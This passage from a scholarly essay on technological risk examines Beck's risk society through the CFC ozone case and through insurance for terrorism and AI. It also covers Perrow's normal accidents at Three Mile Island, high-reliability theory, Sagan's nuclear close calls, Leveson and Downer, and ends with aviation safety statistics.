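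Nobody could say how bad the damage would be. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. It raised the figure to about 16% in 1979 but had cut it to between 2% and 4% by 1984, so the danger seemed to be shrinking. In 1985, however, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. NASA satellites had also recorded the low values, but the data-processing software had flagged them as likely errors.

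In 1974, Molina and Rowland considered reactions between gases, which destroy ozone mainly at about 40 kilometers up, but not reactions on clouds. Lower down, most of the chlorine is in compounds that do not attack ozone. But the Antarctic stratosphere gets so cold in winter that thin clouds form, and reactions on the surface of the cloud particles turn those compounds into forms that sunlight readily breaks apart. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone very quickly. Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed this explanation in 1986, and expeditions to Antarctica soon confirmed it.

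Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. At first, the treaty only required countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Later amendments ended almost all production in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010. A 2022 assessment for the United Nations projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

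The case fits much of what Beck says. The danger came from a successful product, the effects were worldwide, and even experts who knew of the danger could not calculate its size. But eleven years before the ozone hole was discovered, chemists had correctly predicted that ozone would decline and explained the basic mechanism, which gave governments enough information to act. The ozone layer is also recovering, although people who got skin cancer because of the damage cannot be fully compensated.

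Organized irresponsibility fits less well. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, whereas carbon dioxide comes from almost everyone, so governments knew whom to regulate, and those companies were able to develop substitutes. The treaty does support Beck's more hopeful claim that global risks would push countries that otherwise wanted nothing to do with one another to cooperate, since every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it.

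The case shows a large foresight gap that opened around 1930 and later narrowed through research. It doesn't support the share version of the thesis, in which people get worse at predicting the effects of what they do, but it lends some support to the worst-case version. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that bromine attacks ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought that if the industry had built its products around bromine, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to understand it. As far as anyone can tell, the industry chose chlorine for reasons that had nothing to do with the ozone layer.

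In 2006, Beck described the unforeseen harm from CFCs as global warming, which he thought followed from the loss of ozone. By 2011 he had changed the harm to cancer. CFCs do warm the planet, but mainly because they trap heat themselves, as the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan showed in 1975. Many of the substitutes spare the ozone layer but also trap heat, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut back on those too.

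### Insurance as a test

Beck used insurance to tell the new risks from the old ones. He wrote in *Risk Society* that nuclear plants "are not privately insured or insurable". The test is attractive because insurers have their own money at stake. If no insurer will cover a plant at any price, there is reason to doubt an executive who says it is perfectly safe.

The claim about nuclear plants is only partly true. Insurers do cover nuclear accidents, but only the first part of the cost of a severe one. In the United States, private insurers cover each reactor site for about $500 million. Above that, all reactor operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to about that amount. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion.

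The attacks of September 11, 2001, which Beck considered "utterly improbable according to every logic of risk", were a harder test. American insurers had routinely covered terrorism at no extra charge. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, found that the system still compensated the losses reasonably well, and that insurers and the government then managed to keep offering cover in many contexts. They concluded that this challenged many of Beck's claims about catastrophes and insurability.

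*Governing Alongside the Specter of Risk Society* (Bougen, 2009) follows the debates in Congress. Fifteen days after the attacks, the insurance industry told a hearing that terrorism cover would become impossible to provide. Four weeks later, the aviation director of the New Orleans airport told another hearing what insurers had offered the airport. The last column of the table shows each annual premium divided by the amount of cover.

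| Offer | Cover | Annual premium | Premium per $1 million of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks, nearly all risks including terrorism | $300 million | $321,000 | $1,070 |
| First terrorism offer afterwards | $50 million | $450,000 | $9,000 |
| Second offer | $50 million | just over $300,000 | just over $6,000 |
| Additional offer, late October | $100 million | $573,000 | $5,730 |

The airport could not buy any terrorism cover in late September. A month later it could, before Congress had provided any support, but each million dollars of cover cost at least five times what the airport had previously paid for the same amount of cover against nearly all risks. In 2002 Congress passed a law under which the federal government shares the largest losses. The law was meant to be temporary, but Congress has repeatedly extended it. One legislator had worried that the insurers "might be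 taking advantage of us".

The insurers had not learned to calculate the risk. Four years later one of them told Congress that much of their work on terrorism "really is guesswork". This seems fairly normal. In *Uncertain Business*, Ericson and Doyle studied insurance against early death, disability, earthquakes and terrorism, and found that scientific data were often missing, contradictory or ignored. Bradley (2025) notes in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that the usual ways of pricing catastrophe cover leave out uncertainty about the models themselves.

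An insurer can cover a risk it cannot calculate because it limits how much it might have to pay. A company that sells $50 million of terrorism cover does not need to know whether an attack would do $1 billion or $100 billion of damage. So the existence of insurance against a risk does not show that anyone can calculate it.

A lack of insurance doesn't show that a risk is incalculable either. If 10,000 houses each have a 1% chance of burning down in a year, independently of one another, an insurer can expect about 100 fires and will almost never see more than 130. Suppose instead that 10,000 companies use the same software, which has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once. The expected number of claims is still 100, but the insurer will get none in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. The probability is equally well known in both cases, but an insurer with enough money for 130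 claims could not survive a software failure.

This is one reason insurers have been nervous about AI, since thousands of customers may depend on the same model. Most ordinary liability policies did not mention AI, so insurers could end up covering it without having charged for it, as they had with terrorism. In 2025 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, drafted optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI, for use from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader exclusion for some of its professional and management policies. But insurers were also starting to sell AI cover separately. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering policies, developed by a startup called Armilla, that pay for certain legal claims if a company's AI tool performs worse than expected. The exclusions and the new products resemble how insurers handled terrorism after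 2001, and we can't learn much from either about how dangerous AI is.

Beck later softened his position. According to Bougen, he accepted in 2002 that private insurers would continue to help cover terrorism, and that the conflict would be over how businesses, insurers and states divided the costs. This view is more accurate than calling the risks uninsurable, because somebody bears the losses above the cap, usually taxpayers or the victims. Ericson and Doyle warn that insurers can make people less secure by withdrawing suddenly or leaving some groups without cover.

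### Anticipation and actual harm

Beck said that risk "means the anticipation of catastrophe", and he called it irrelevant whether the world was objectively safer. People who expect a disaster feel compelled to act. His thesis about risk society is therefore about what occupies people and their governments. Falling accident rates cannot refute it, nor can the objection that people in rich countries live longer and safer lives than almost anyone before them.

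The historian Lawrence Culver, one of the scholars who met Beck in Munich in 2010, doubts in *Revisiting Risk Society* that people today are more aware of risk than people were during the Cold War. Governments then held nuclear drills and planned to evacuate cities, and during the Cuban missile crisis many people feared that civilization could end at any moment. Culver compares this with today's airport security, which he finds tedious. Beck could reply that nuclear weapons are themselves a product of modern science, but this would move the start of the risk society back to about 1945, well before the environmental problems on which he based the concept.

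Beck's definition also has the odd consequence that a harm nobody anticipates is not a risk. Nobody anticipated any harm from CFCs in 1970, so they posed no risk in this sense, although they were already rising toward the ozone layer. They became a risk in 1974, when Molina and Rowland predicted that they would damage it. Risk in this sense can therefore rise while the foresight gap narrows, and a society that foresaw none of the harm it was causing would have no risks at all. The philosophers Scott Campbell and Greg Currie argue in *Against Beck* (2006) that his attempt to identify risk with the perception of risk fails.

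Beck did not always keep to this definition. He also wrote that the range of potential catastrophes grows with scientific and technological progress, and that consequences become less calculable as technical abilities increase. These claims are close to the thesis that power outgrows foresight. They are about the world, so they could be false no matter how worried people are. Beck offered examples but no measurements, and accident statistics bear on the claims only indirectly, because the worst possible disaster can get worse even in years without accidents.

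### Are the dangers chosen?

The British anthropologist Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky offered a different explanation of modern fears in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that every society faces more dangers than it can attend to, and that the ones it selects reflect how people live together and whom they want to blame. Douglas had done fieldwork among the Lele in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Lele suffered from fevers, tuberculosis, leprosy and many other diseases, but worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they linked to particular kinds of wrongdoing.

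Douglas and Wildavsky applied this to the American environmental movement. A voluntary group without strong leadership has trouble keeping its members, and it can hold them together by warning of a threat from the corrupt world outside. Dangers that are invisible, worldwide and irreversible suit this purpose especially well. This is awkward for Beck, because his global risks have much the same features.

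Beck replied that modern risks really are different because they arise from human decisions, whereas people in earlier societies could blame their misfortunes on gods, demons or fate. But the Lele often blamed other people, whom they accused of deliberate sorcery. Beck also complained, in *Living in the world risk society*, that research in Douglas's tradition treats every dispute about risk as a way of preserving the existing order. He thought these disputes could also overturn it, for example by turning the public against a powerful industry.

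Neither reply deals with selection, and Beck more or less accepts that it happens. In the same lecture, he describes Europeans worrying about the climate and Americans worrying about terrorism, each group thinking the other hysterical. If risk is only anticipation, he cannot say which group is right, or how either differs from the Lele. To do so, he needs evidence about the hazards themselves. There is plenty for CFCs, since anyone with the right instruments can measure the chlorine and the missing ozone. Culture may explain why Americans gave up spray cans sooner than most Europeans did, but it does not explain the loss of ozone.

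Dying forests are a recurring example in *Risk Society*. In the early 1980s some West German scientists warned that air pollution would kill large areas of forest within years, and Beck wrote of a "final and eternal autumn". The French worried much less about their own trees, and many saw the alarm as a German obsession, which they called *le waldsterben*. The West German government made power plants remove most of the sulfur from their smoke. Pollution had killed whole forests in the mountains along the Czech border, but the general collapse never came. Scientists still disagree about how much the filters helped and how far the warnings had overstated the danger.

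## Charles Perrow: accidents that complex systems make inevitable

In 1979 Charles Perrow wrote a paper for the presidential commission investigating the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He examined the part that organizations had played and asked why the people running the plant could not tell what was happening to it. He published his account in 1981 as *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* and extended it to aircraft, ships, dams and chemical plants in a 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*. He concluded that some accidents come from the way a system is put together, and that better training, better equipment and more care make them rarer but cannot rule them out.

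### What happened at Three Mile Island

The reactor heated water under such high pressure that it did not boil. This water passed its heat to a separate supply of water in the steam generators, which did boil and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the reactor's pressure steady. The accident began at about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, and went roughly as follows:

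1. The pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked past a faulty valve into the equipment that purified their supply.
2. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left two valves closed after a routine test, so no water reached the steam generators and the reactor began to overheat.
3. A relief valve on the pressurizer opened to let out pressure, and the reactor shut itself down. The fuel went on giving off heat, as it does for days after a shutdown, so it still needed cooling.
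4. The relief valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room indicated that it had closed.
5. Other pumps automatically began to inject fresh cooling water at high pressure.
6. The operators saw the pressurizer filling up and cut the injection back.
7. The reactor lost more water than it gained, until the top of the core was uncovered and began to melt.

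The light was misleading because it showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators could have checked the drain pipe behind the valve for heat, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so a hot pipe was weak evidence that the valve had failed to close.

The operators cut back the cooling because the pressurizer was filling with water. They had learned in training never to let it fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a sudden change in pressure could damage the system. They also had no instrument that measured the depth of water over the core, so they judged it from the pressurizer, since a full pressurizer ordinarily meant a full reactor. This time water was boiling inside the reactor, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer while the core was losing water.

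About two hours passed before someone who had just arrived at the plant worked out what was wrong. So many alarms had gone off that the operators had to silence some of them, and the computer's printout of the plant's data fell an hour and a half behind. That afternoon hydrogen exploded in the containment building, causing a pressure spike. One operator later testified that they "kind of wrote it off" as a faulty instrument, which was reasonable because other instruments were faulty. In 1981 Perrow still thought the core had not melted. Engineers later looked inside and found that about half of it had, although the containment building had held and little radiation had escaped.

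The presidential commission named the operators' actions as the major cause. Perrow objected that few people would have called these actions errors beforehand. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, shared the operators' fear of overfilling the pressurizer.

### Warnings that did not reach the operators

Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had described almost the same accident in a report that reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in November 1977. He explained that the pressurizer could fill while the reactor was losing water, and that operators might then cut back the injection. The NRC replied that it understood the problem, but it told nobody else. Babcock & Wilcox received the report in April 1978 and answered nine months later that it had already considered these matters.

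Much of the Three Mile Island accident had already happened once. On September 24, 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the injection. The plant was running at only 9% of its capacity, and they found the open valve in time. Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer to investigate, and he proposed warning every plant with similar equipment. His superiors agreed and sent a memo to the customer service department, where it stalled for months. When a colleague of the engineers met the responsible manager at a water cooler and asked about it, the manager said something like "no problem" and hurried off, leaving the colleague unsure which problem he meant. The company sent out the warning soon after the accident at Three Mile Island.

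This looks like unheeded harm. Michelson had predicted both the mechanism and the operators' response, nearly as precisely as the Thiokol engineers warned of the danger before the *Challenger* launch. Perrow still insisted that a normal accident is "unforeseeable" and that people pick out its warnings afterwards. Utilities sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and it had no reasonable system for analyzing them, so a correct warning looked much like all the warnings that came to nothing. Advice about one type of leak also helps only operators who know they have that type. The instructions Babcock & Wilcox sent out after the accident proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and the revised version was closer to the old advice.

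These are good explanations of why the warnings failed, but they don't show that the accident was unforeseeable. Still, nobody had predicted the combination of closed emergency valves, a relief valve that already leaked and a misleading indicator light, all on the same morning. Perrow's argument is most convincing about combinations like this.

### Complexity and coupling

A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that the operators cannot see. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from a late stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in one stage can cause a puzzling temperature in the other. Perrow called the opposite kind of system linear. On an assembly line, for example, when a machine breaks down, the stations after it run out of work, and everyone can see why.

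A tightly coupled system has so little slack that a disturbance in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. The steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in designs from other companies.

In 1981 Perrow listed four marks of a normal accident. Its warning signs make sense only in retrospect. The equipment or design fails in several ways. Operators make mistakes, though usually nobody regards them as mistakes until the accident is understood. The failures together do much more damage than they would separately. Perrow called this last mark negative synergy, and wrote that in such systems minus two plus minus two can equal minus five thousand.

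Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, sorted familiar systems by both properties. Some of his examples are:

| | Linear | Interactively complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tightly coupled** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loosely coupled** | Assembly lines, post offices, trade schools | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

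Perrow expected normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because people then lack the time they need to understand the problem. A dam is tightly coupled, since nobody can stop the water once the wall gives way, but it is simple enough that engineers can usually understand what broke. A university is complex because it is full of unplanned interactions, which its members mostly welcome. If one causes trouble, the university has time to find another dean or reverse a decision.

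Testing cannot solve this, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Doubling the parts to 200 raises those figures to 19,900 and about 1.3 million. Most of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can check them all. Perrow noted that the nuclear industry trained its operators for accidents with one main cause, although most real reactor accidents had involved several failures.

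Perrow's theory gives a reason why the foresight gap might grow, which Jonas's argument lacked. If engineers make a technology more powerful by connecting more parts, the number of possible surprises will probably grow faster than the number of people looking for them. But a technology can also become more powerful without becoming more complex. Perrow's example was the jet engine, which is simpler than the piston engine.

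### When safety devices cause accidents

Perrow thought safety devices could make matters worse because they are also parts, and can interact with the rest of the system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium, which the designers had added for safety, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators were testing a new safety system when they lost control of the reactor.

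Backups also help less than multiplying their failure rates would lead you to expect. Suppose an emergency pump fails once in 1,000 times the operators need it. Two pumps that fail independently will both fail once in a million times. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables every pump at once, such as a flood or an error in the maintenance manual, both pumps will fail about once in 10,000 times, and a third pump will hardly help. If each extra pump also has a 1 in 50,000 chance of disabling the cooling in some new way, the second pump still reduces the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,300, but the third raises it to about 1 in 7,100.

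People may also take more risks when they have a backup. Each joint in *Challenger*'s boosters had two O-rings. The managers who approved the launch were partly relying on the second to hold if the first failed, but cold weather affected both.

The American political scientist Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to guards at nuclear sites. An extra guard might be a thief, the others might pay less attention because they expect a colleague to act, and managers might take more risks because they feel protected. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a site that kept adding guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three ideas. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that such arguments are only a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, and do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more. Sagan accepted this. The second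 pump in the earlier example was likewise well worth having.

### Who should be in control

Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of management. In a tightly coupled system there is no time for discussion, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole, so they should decide and everyone else should follow the procedure. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways that only the operators on the spot are likely to understand, so they need the freedom to depart from the procedure. A system with both properties needs both kinds of control at once, which he considered difficult and perhaps impossible. He found that designers and managers usually centralized too much.

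One proposed solution is to change who is in charge according to the situation. On American aircraft carriers, which have a strict chain of command, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), point out that this works because calling off a landing is almost always safe at sea, so the sailor does not need to know what is happening elsewhere. But at busy airports, pilots who called off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

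Perrow's dilemma is therefore less serious where one action is always safe, because then anyone can have the authority to take it. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such action. They believed that leaving the injection on would damage the system, so they cut the injection back, which uncovered the core.

### The disasters that Perrow left out

Perrow said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not normal accidents. In each case designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes that they could have avoided. But readers often credit him with predicting the great industrial disasters of the 1980s. A review in MIT Technology Review, *Normal Accidents* (2000), said that these four had borne out his warnings "perfectly".

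He took longer to decide about Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors. That year, the abstract of his article *Fukushima and the Inevitability of Accidents* still connected the disaster with the normal accidents that complex, tightly coupled systems inevitably have. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) wrote that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident. The company that ran the Fukushima plant had just admitted that it knew of the danger from earthquakes and tsunamis and chose to ignore it. He thought complexity and coupling had made the disaster worse but management had caused it, which moved Fukushima from unforeseen to unheeded harm in the terms used here.

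In 1984 Perrow expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and Chernobyl happened two years later. He did not count Chernobyl as a normal accident, so we can learn little about his theory from his being right.

His original example, Three Mile Island, also fits his 2012 definition poorly. He now defined a normal accident as one where "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway. But in the encyclopedia entry he had said that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard. By his account, three auxiliary pumps had been out of service for two weeks, in violation of federal rules. He may have been right that even a careful company would eventually have had an accident, but the 1979 accident cannot show this.

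Hindsight makes the category even harder to apply. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, gives the example of a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. Federal safety inspectors visited it after a leak from the company's plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people, and they found nothing wrong. Nine months later the West Virginia plant had a similar leak, though of a less toxic gas, and about 135 people went to hospital. The inspectors returned and found "an accident waiting to happen". If investigators can find negligence after almost any accident, few accidents may be classed as normal, and it is hard to know whether this is because normal accidents are rare or because investigators look for someone to blame.

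Accidents also do not always become catastrophes. Perrow cites a US government estimate that American plants had 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as catastrophic as Bhopal. None killed people on that scale, because the wind was blowing the other way, few people lived nearby, or some other necessary condition was absent. He took this as evidence that it is very hard to kill thousands of people at once by accident.

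### Modules

Perrow's remedy was to change the structure. In a modular system, designers divide the whole into units with few connections between them, so that a failure in one unit stays there and engineers can test each unit separately. If any two parts of a 100-part system can interact, there are 4,950 pairs to consider. Dividing the parts into ten modules of ten, with a single connection between each pair of modules, reduces that number to 495.

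Perrow saw the same principle in banking. After the Great Depression, American law kept ordinary banks separate from investment firms, so losses in one business were less likely to spread to the other. Congress removed the barrier in 1999. Perrow thought this contributed to the financial crisis of 2008, although he blamed the crisis mainly on fraud and unheeded warnings. When the year 2000 began, many computers failed because they could not handle the new date, but the failures stayed isolated. This reassured Perrow, who concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

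If Perrow is right, the danger depends on how people organize their technology as well as on how powerful it is. Ten small reactors with separate cooling systems, for example, can supply as much electricity as one large reactor. The thesis that power outgrows foresight then describes a tendency, which arises because complex and tightly coupled designs are often cheaper to run. Perrow wrote that Canadian reactors were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. American companies had enlarged a small naval reactor to save money. A company that chooses a safer design pays more to run it every day, even though the accident it avoids might never have happened.

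Perrow concluded that people should abandon potentially catastrophic systems that cannot be made modular, including existing nuclear plants.

### Organizations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that seemed likely to have terrible accidents but rarely did. Its members included the political scientist Todd La Porte, the physicist Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who studied organizational behavior. The psychologist Karl Weick joined them soon after. They spent time with air traffic controllers, a California electricity company and the crews of two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Bourrier (2011) says in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* that they chose these cases deliberately and never set out to test a large sample.

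Roberts reports in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that decisions on the carriers followed the hierarchy during routine work but moved in an emergency to whoever knew most about the problem. People trained continually and watched each other work. The carriers had twenty different communication devices, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice. Weick and his colleagues later added attitudes to this list, such as a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to accept simple explanations.

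The researchers also found organizations that avoided learning the most important things by trial and error, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial". This partly answers Wildavsky's case for trial and error. Crews can learn from simulations and near misses. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists both among the theory's recommendations, along with imagining how things might fail.

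Dulac and colleagues accept the good safety record of air traffic control but think it supports Perrow. The system is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors with limited connections, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to have time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime also have slack, since they can delay flights or send aircraft elsewhere. The original researchers wrote that people in these organizations had "nearly full knowledge" of their technology, which is the opposite of interactive complexity.

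The technology was also stable. Leveson and colleagues noted that air traffic control had hardly changed in thirty years, partly because attempts to modernize it had failed. Safety was either the purpose of these organizations or easy to put first, whereas a chemical company also has to meet its production goals. The research shows that people can run a dangerous technology very well once they understand it and stop changing it, but it gives much less reason to expect that they can keep up with one that changes every year.

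### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested both theories against formerly secret records of American nuclear forces. He chose a case that should have strongly favored high-reliability theory over Perrow's, because the forces had plenty of money and strict discipline, and everyone involved had a strong interest in avoiding an accidental war.

Sagan found a series of close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. The alarm he set off reached an air base in Wisconsin as a signal that war might have begun. Pilots were in their aircraft and ready to take off when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. A few days later, radar operators detected a satellite near Cuba just as someone was running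 a test tape that simulated a missile attack. The operators briefly believed, and reported, that an attack was under way.

In a summary also titled *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons for such events. Backup devices in complex organizations conceal failures that affect several devices at once, tight coupling spreads failures quickly, and people learn too little from near-accidents because they protect the interests of their own group. Perrow accepted the third reason, which goes beyond his original theory. An officer who reports a near-accident may harm his career or his unit's reputation, so the people running even a well-designed system may not get the information they need.

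Sagan concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. But no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, and Leveson and colleagues point out that one could read the same close calls as evidence of a well-defended system. Sagan partly conceded this, saying in a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* that the military did worse than people knew but better than they could reasonably have expected. It is hard to say how much of the military's success was luck. The officer on the runway might count as a safeguard, since organizations employ people partly for their common sense, but nobody had planned for him to be there.

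### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. Leveson and colleagues use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 as an example. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced brief false signals from the sensors that detected landing. This was normal, and engineers expected it. The software, following its specification, treated the signals as a landing and switched off the engines, causing the lander to crash. Every part had worked correctly, but the designers had overlooked how two of them would interact.

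No backup would have helped, because a second copy of the software would have switched off the engines too. This strengthens Perrow's point about interactions, which can cause an accident even if no part fails. But Leveson and colleagues reject his pessimism. They say he considered hardly any way of improving safety except adding backups, which is among the least effective. Engineers can also make a system safer, and often simpler, by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one or shaping plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires.

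Dulac and colleagues add that safety does not always require prediction. Shipbuilders provide lifeboats without knowing what might sink the ship. Such precautions are a form of the resilience that Wildavsky preferred to anticipation, and like other forms of resilience, they do not help against extinction.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces some of them to decisions made long before anyone used the system. In 1991 an American Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery failed because of a timing error in its software that grew the longer the computer ran. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they assumed nobody would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The soldiers did, and the study blames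 the distance between the contractors who wrote the software and the people who used it.

### Downer on mistaken engineering beliefs

The sociologist John Downer argued in 2011 that some accidents would be unavoidable even if every system were simple and loosely coupled. Engineers have to rely on beliefs about how materials behave and which conditions their tests should cover, and even a very well-founded belief can turn out to be false. Downer called the resulting disasters epistemic accidents.

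His main example was Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988 a Boeing 737 lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed with everyone else alive. Boeing's engineers had expected any tear in the skin to stop at a reinforcing strip and open a small flap, which would release the pressure gently. But this aircraft had made almost 90,000 flights, most of them short hops through salty air. Many tiny cracks along a row of rivets joined up, and the tear ran past the strips.

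Perrow's normal accidents need several failures to coincide, but an accident of this kind needs only one false belief. Downer therefore expected such accidents to be most common in innovative technologies, where engineers have the least experience to correct their beliefs. They can also recur, because every aircraft designed on the same belief has the same weakness. But engineers can learn a great deal from them, while after a normal accident they learn mainly about one combination of failures that may never happen again.

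CFCs fit Downer's account much better than Perrow's. They could damage the ozone layer without any refrigerator malfunctioning, and in 1930 Midgley reasonably believed they were harmless.

The Aloha case only partly supports Downer's argument. American accident investigators put most of the blame on the airline's maintenance program, which had failed to detect the damage, and Boeing had already advised airlines to inspect these joints. As at Three Mile Island, the accident involved a surprise, but people could also have made better use of earlier warnings. Downer's general point does not depend on this case, because a finite number of tests can never cover every condition an aircraft will meet.

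### What would count as refutation

Perrow claimed that normal accidents are inevitable but rare, so years without one are weak evidence against him. If a system has run for N years without an accident, and the risk is the same each year, we can be 95% confident only that the annual risk is below about 3/N. For the roughly eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion, that limit is about 1 in 27. An annual risk of 1 in 100 would be consistent with this record and would still make an explosion more likely than not within seventy years.

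A single accident doesn't prove Perrow right either, because the organization's carelessness may have caused it. To test his theory, researchers would need to measure complexity and coupling from the designs of many systems, without looking at their accident records, and then count normal accidents in each. If these were no more common in the complex, tightly coupled systems, the theory would be wrong. Perrow admitted in a footnote, which Leveson and colleagues quote, that he may have placed some systems on his chart partly from a rough idea of how often they had accidents.

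Leveson and colleagues compare the chart with accident records anyway and find a poor match. Airliners are in the most dangerous corner but have very few accidents, while mining ranks much lower and has many. This is less damaging to Perrow's theory than it seems, because the theory covers only accidents caused by unexpected interactions, and he thought most mining accidents came from single failures. They also cite chemical plants as dangerous factories that Perrow had rated as safe, but his chart puts them in the same corner as nuclear plants. Their better objection is that he treats each industry as uniform, when two reactors can differ greatly in design. They also argue that comparisons make sense only between similar hazards, because even a simple refinery can explode in a way that a bread oven cannot.

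Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker made the most direct attempt to measure Perrow's two variables in the petroleum industry. Perrow wrote that their results supported and extended his theory. In a follow-up study of American refineries, Wolf found more accidental releases of hazardous chemicals at the more complex ones. Comparing plants within one industry avoids the problem that hazards differ between industries. But a complex refinery generally has more pipes and valves than a simple one, so it would leak more often even if its parts never interacted in unexpected ways. Evidence that a larger *proportion* of accidents at complex refineries involved such interactions would support Perrow more strongly.

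High-reliability theory would be in doubt if organizations that followed its advice had as many accidents as similar organizations that didn't follow it. Researchers have seldom made that comparison. Roberts acknowledges that most of them begin by choosing organizations they already consider reliable, so they cannot tell whether unreliable ones do the same things. If researchers stop calling an organization reliable after it has a disaster, no disaster can count as evidence against the theory.

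Leveson's own approach has a similar weakness. She and her colleagues explain accidents as failures to enforce the constraints that keep a system safe, and after any accident an investigator can name a constraint that somebody should have enforced. Analysts could test the approach by listing a system's hazards before it goes into service and checking years later how many of its accidents were on the list. Downer would expect the lists for new kinds of technology to miss the most accidents.

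## Unforeseen and unheeded harm in the historical record

Long runs of accident data test the thesis better than single disasters do, because investigators can nearly always find somebody to blame after a disaster. Accident records count both foreseen and unforeseen harm, so the total gives only an upper limit on the unforeseen part.

### Aircraft, storms and dams

In 1959 American airlines had about 40 fatal accidents for every million departures. Ten years later they had fewer than two, and by the 2010s about 0.1. In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra found that one passenger worldwide died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Airlines carried roughly eight times as many people in the later period, yet annual deaths fell from about 1,100 to fewer than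 250.

Aviation is close to an ideal case for learning from accidents. Investigators reconstruct almost every crash, and manufacturers can correct the same fault on thousands of identical aircraft. No crash is large enough to end this process; the deadliest, a collision between two jumbo jets in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. In the formula U = N × u × h, airlines greatly increased N, but the size of an aircraft limited h, so steady reductions in u were enough to lower U.

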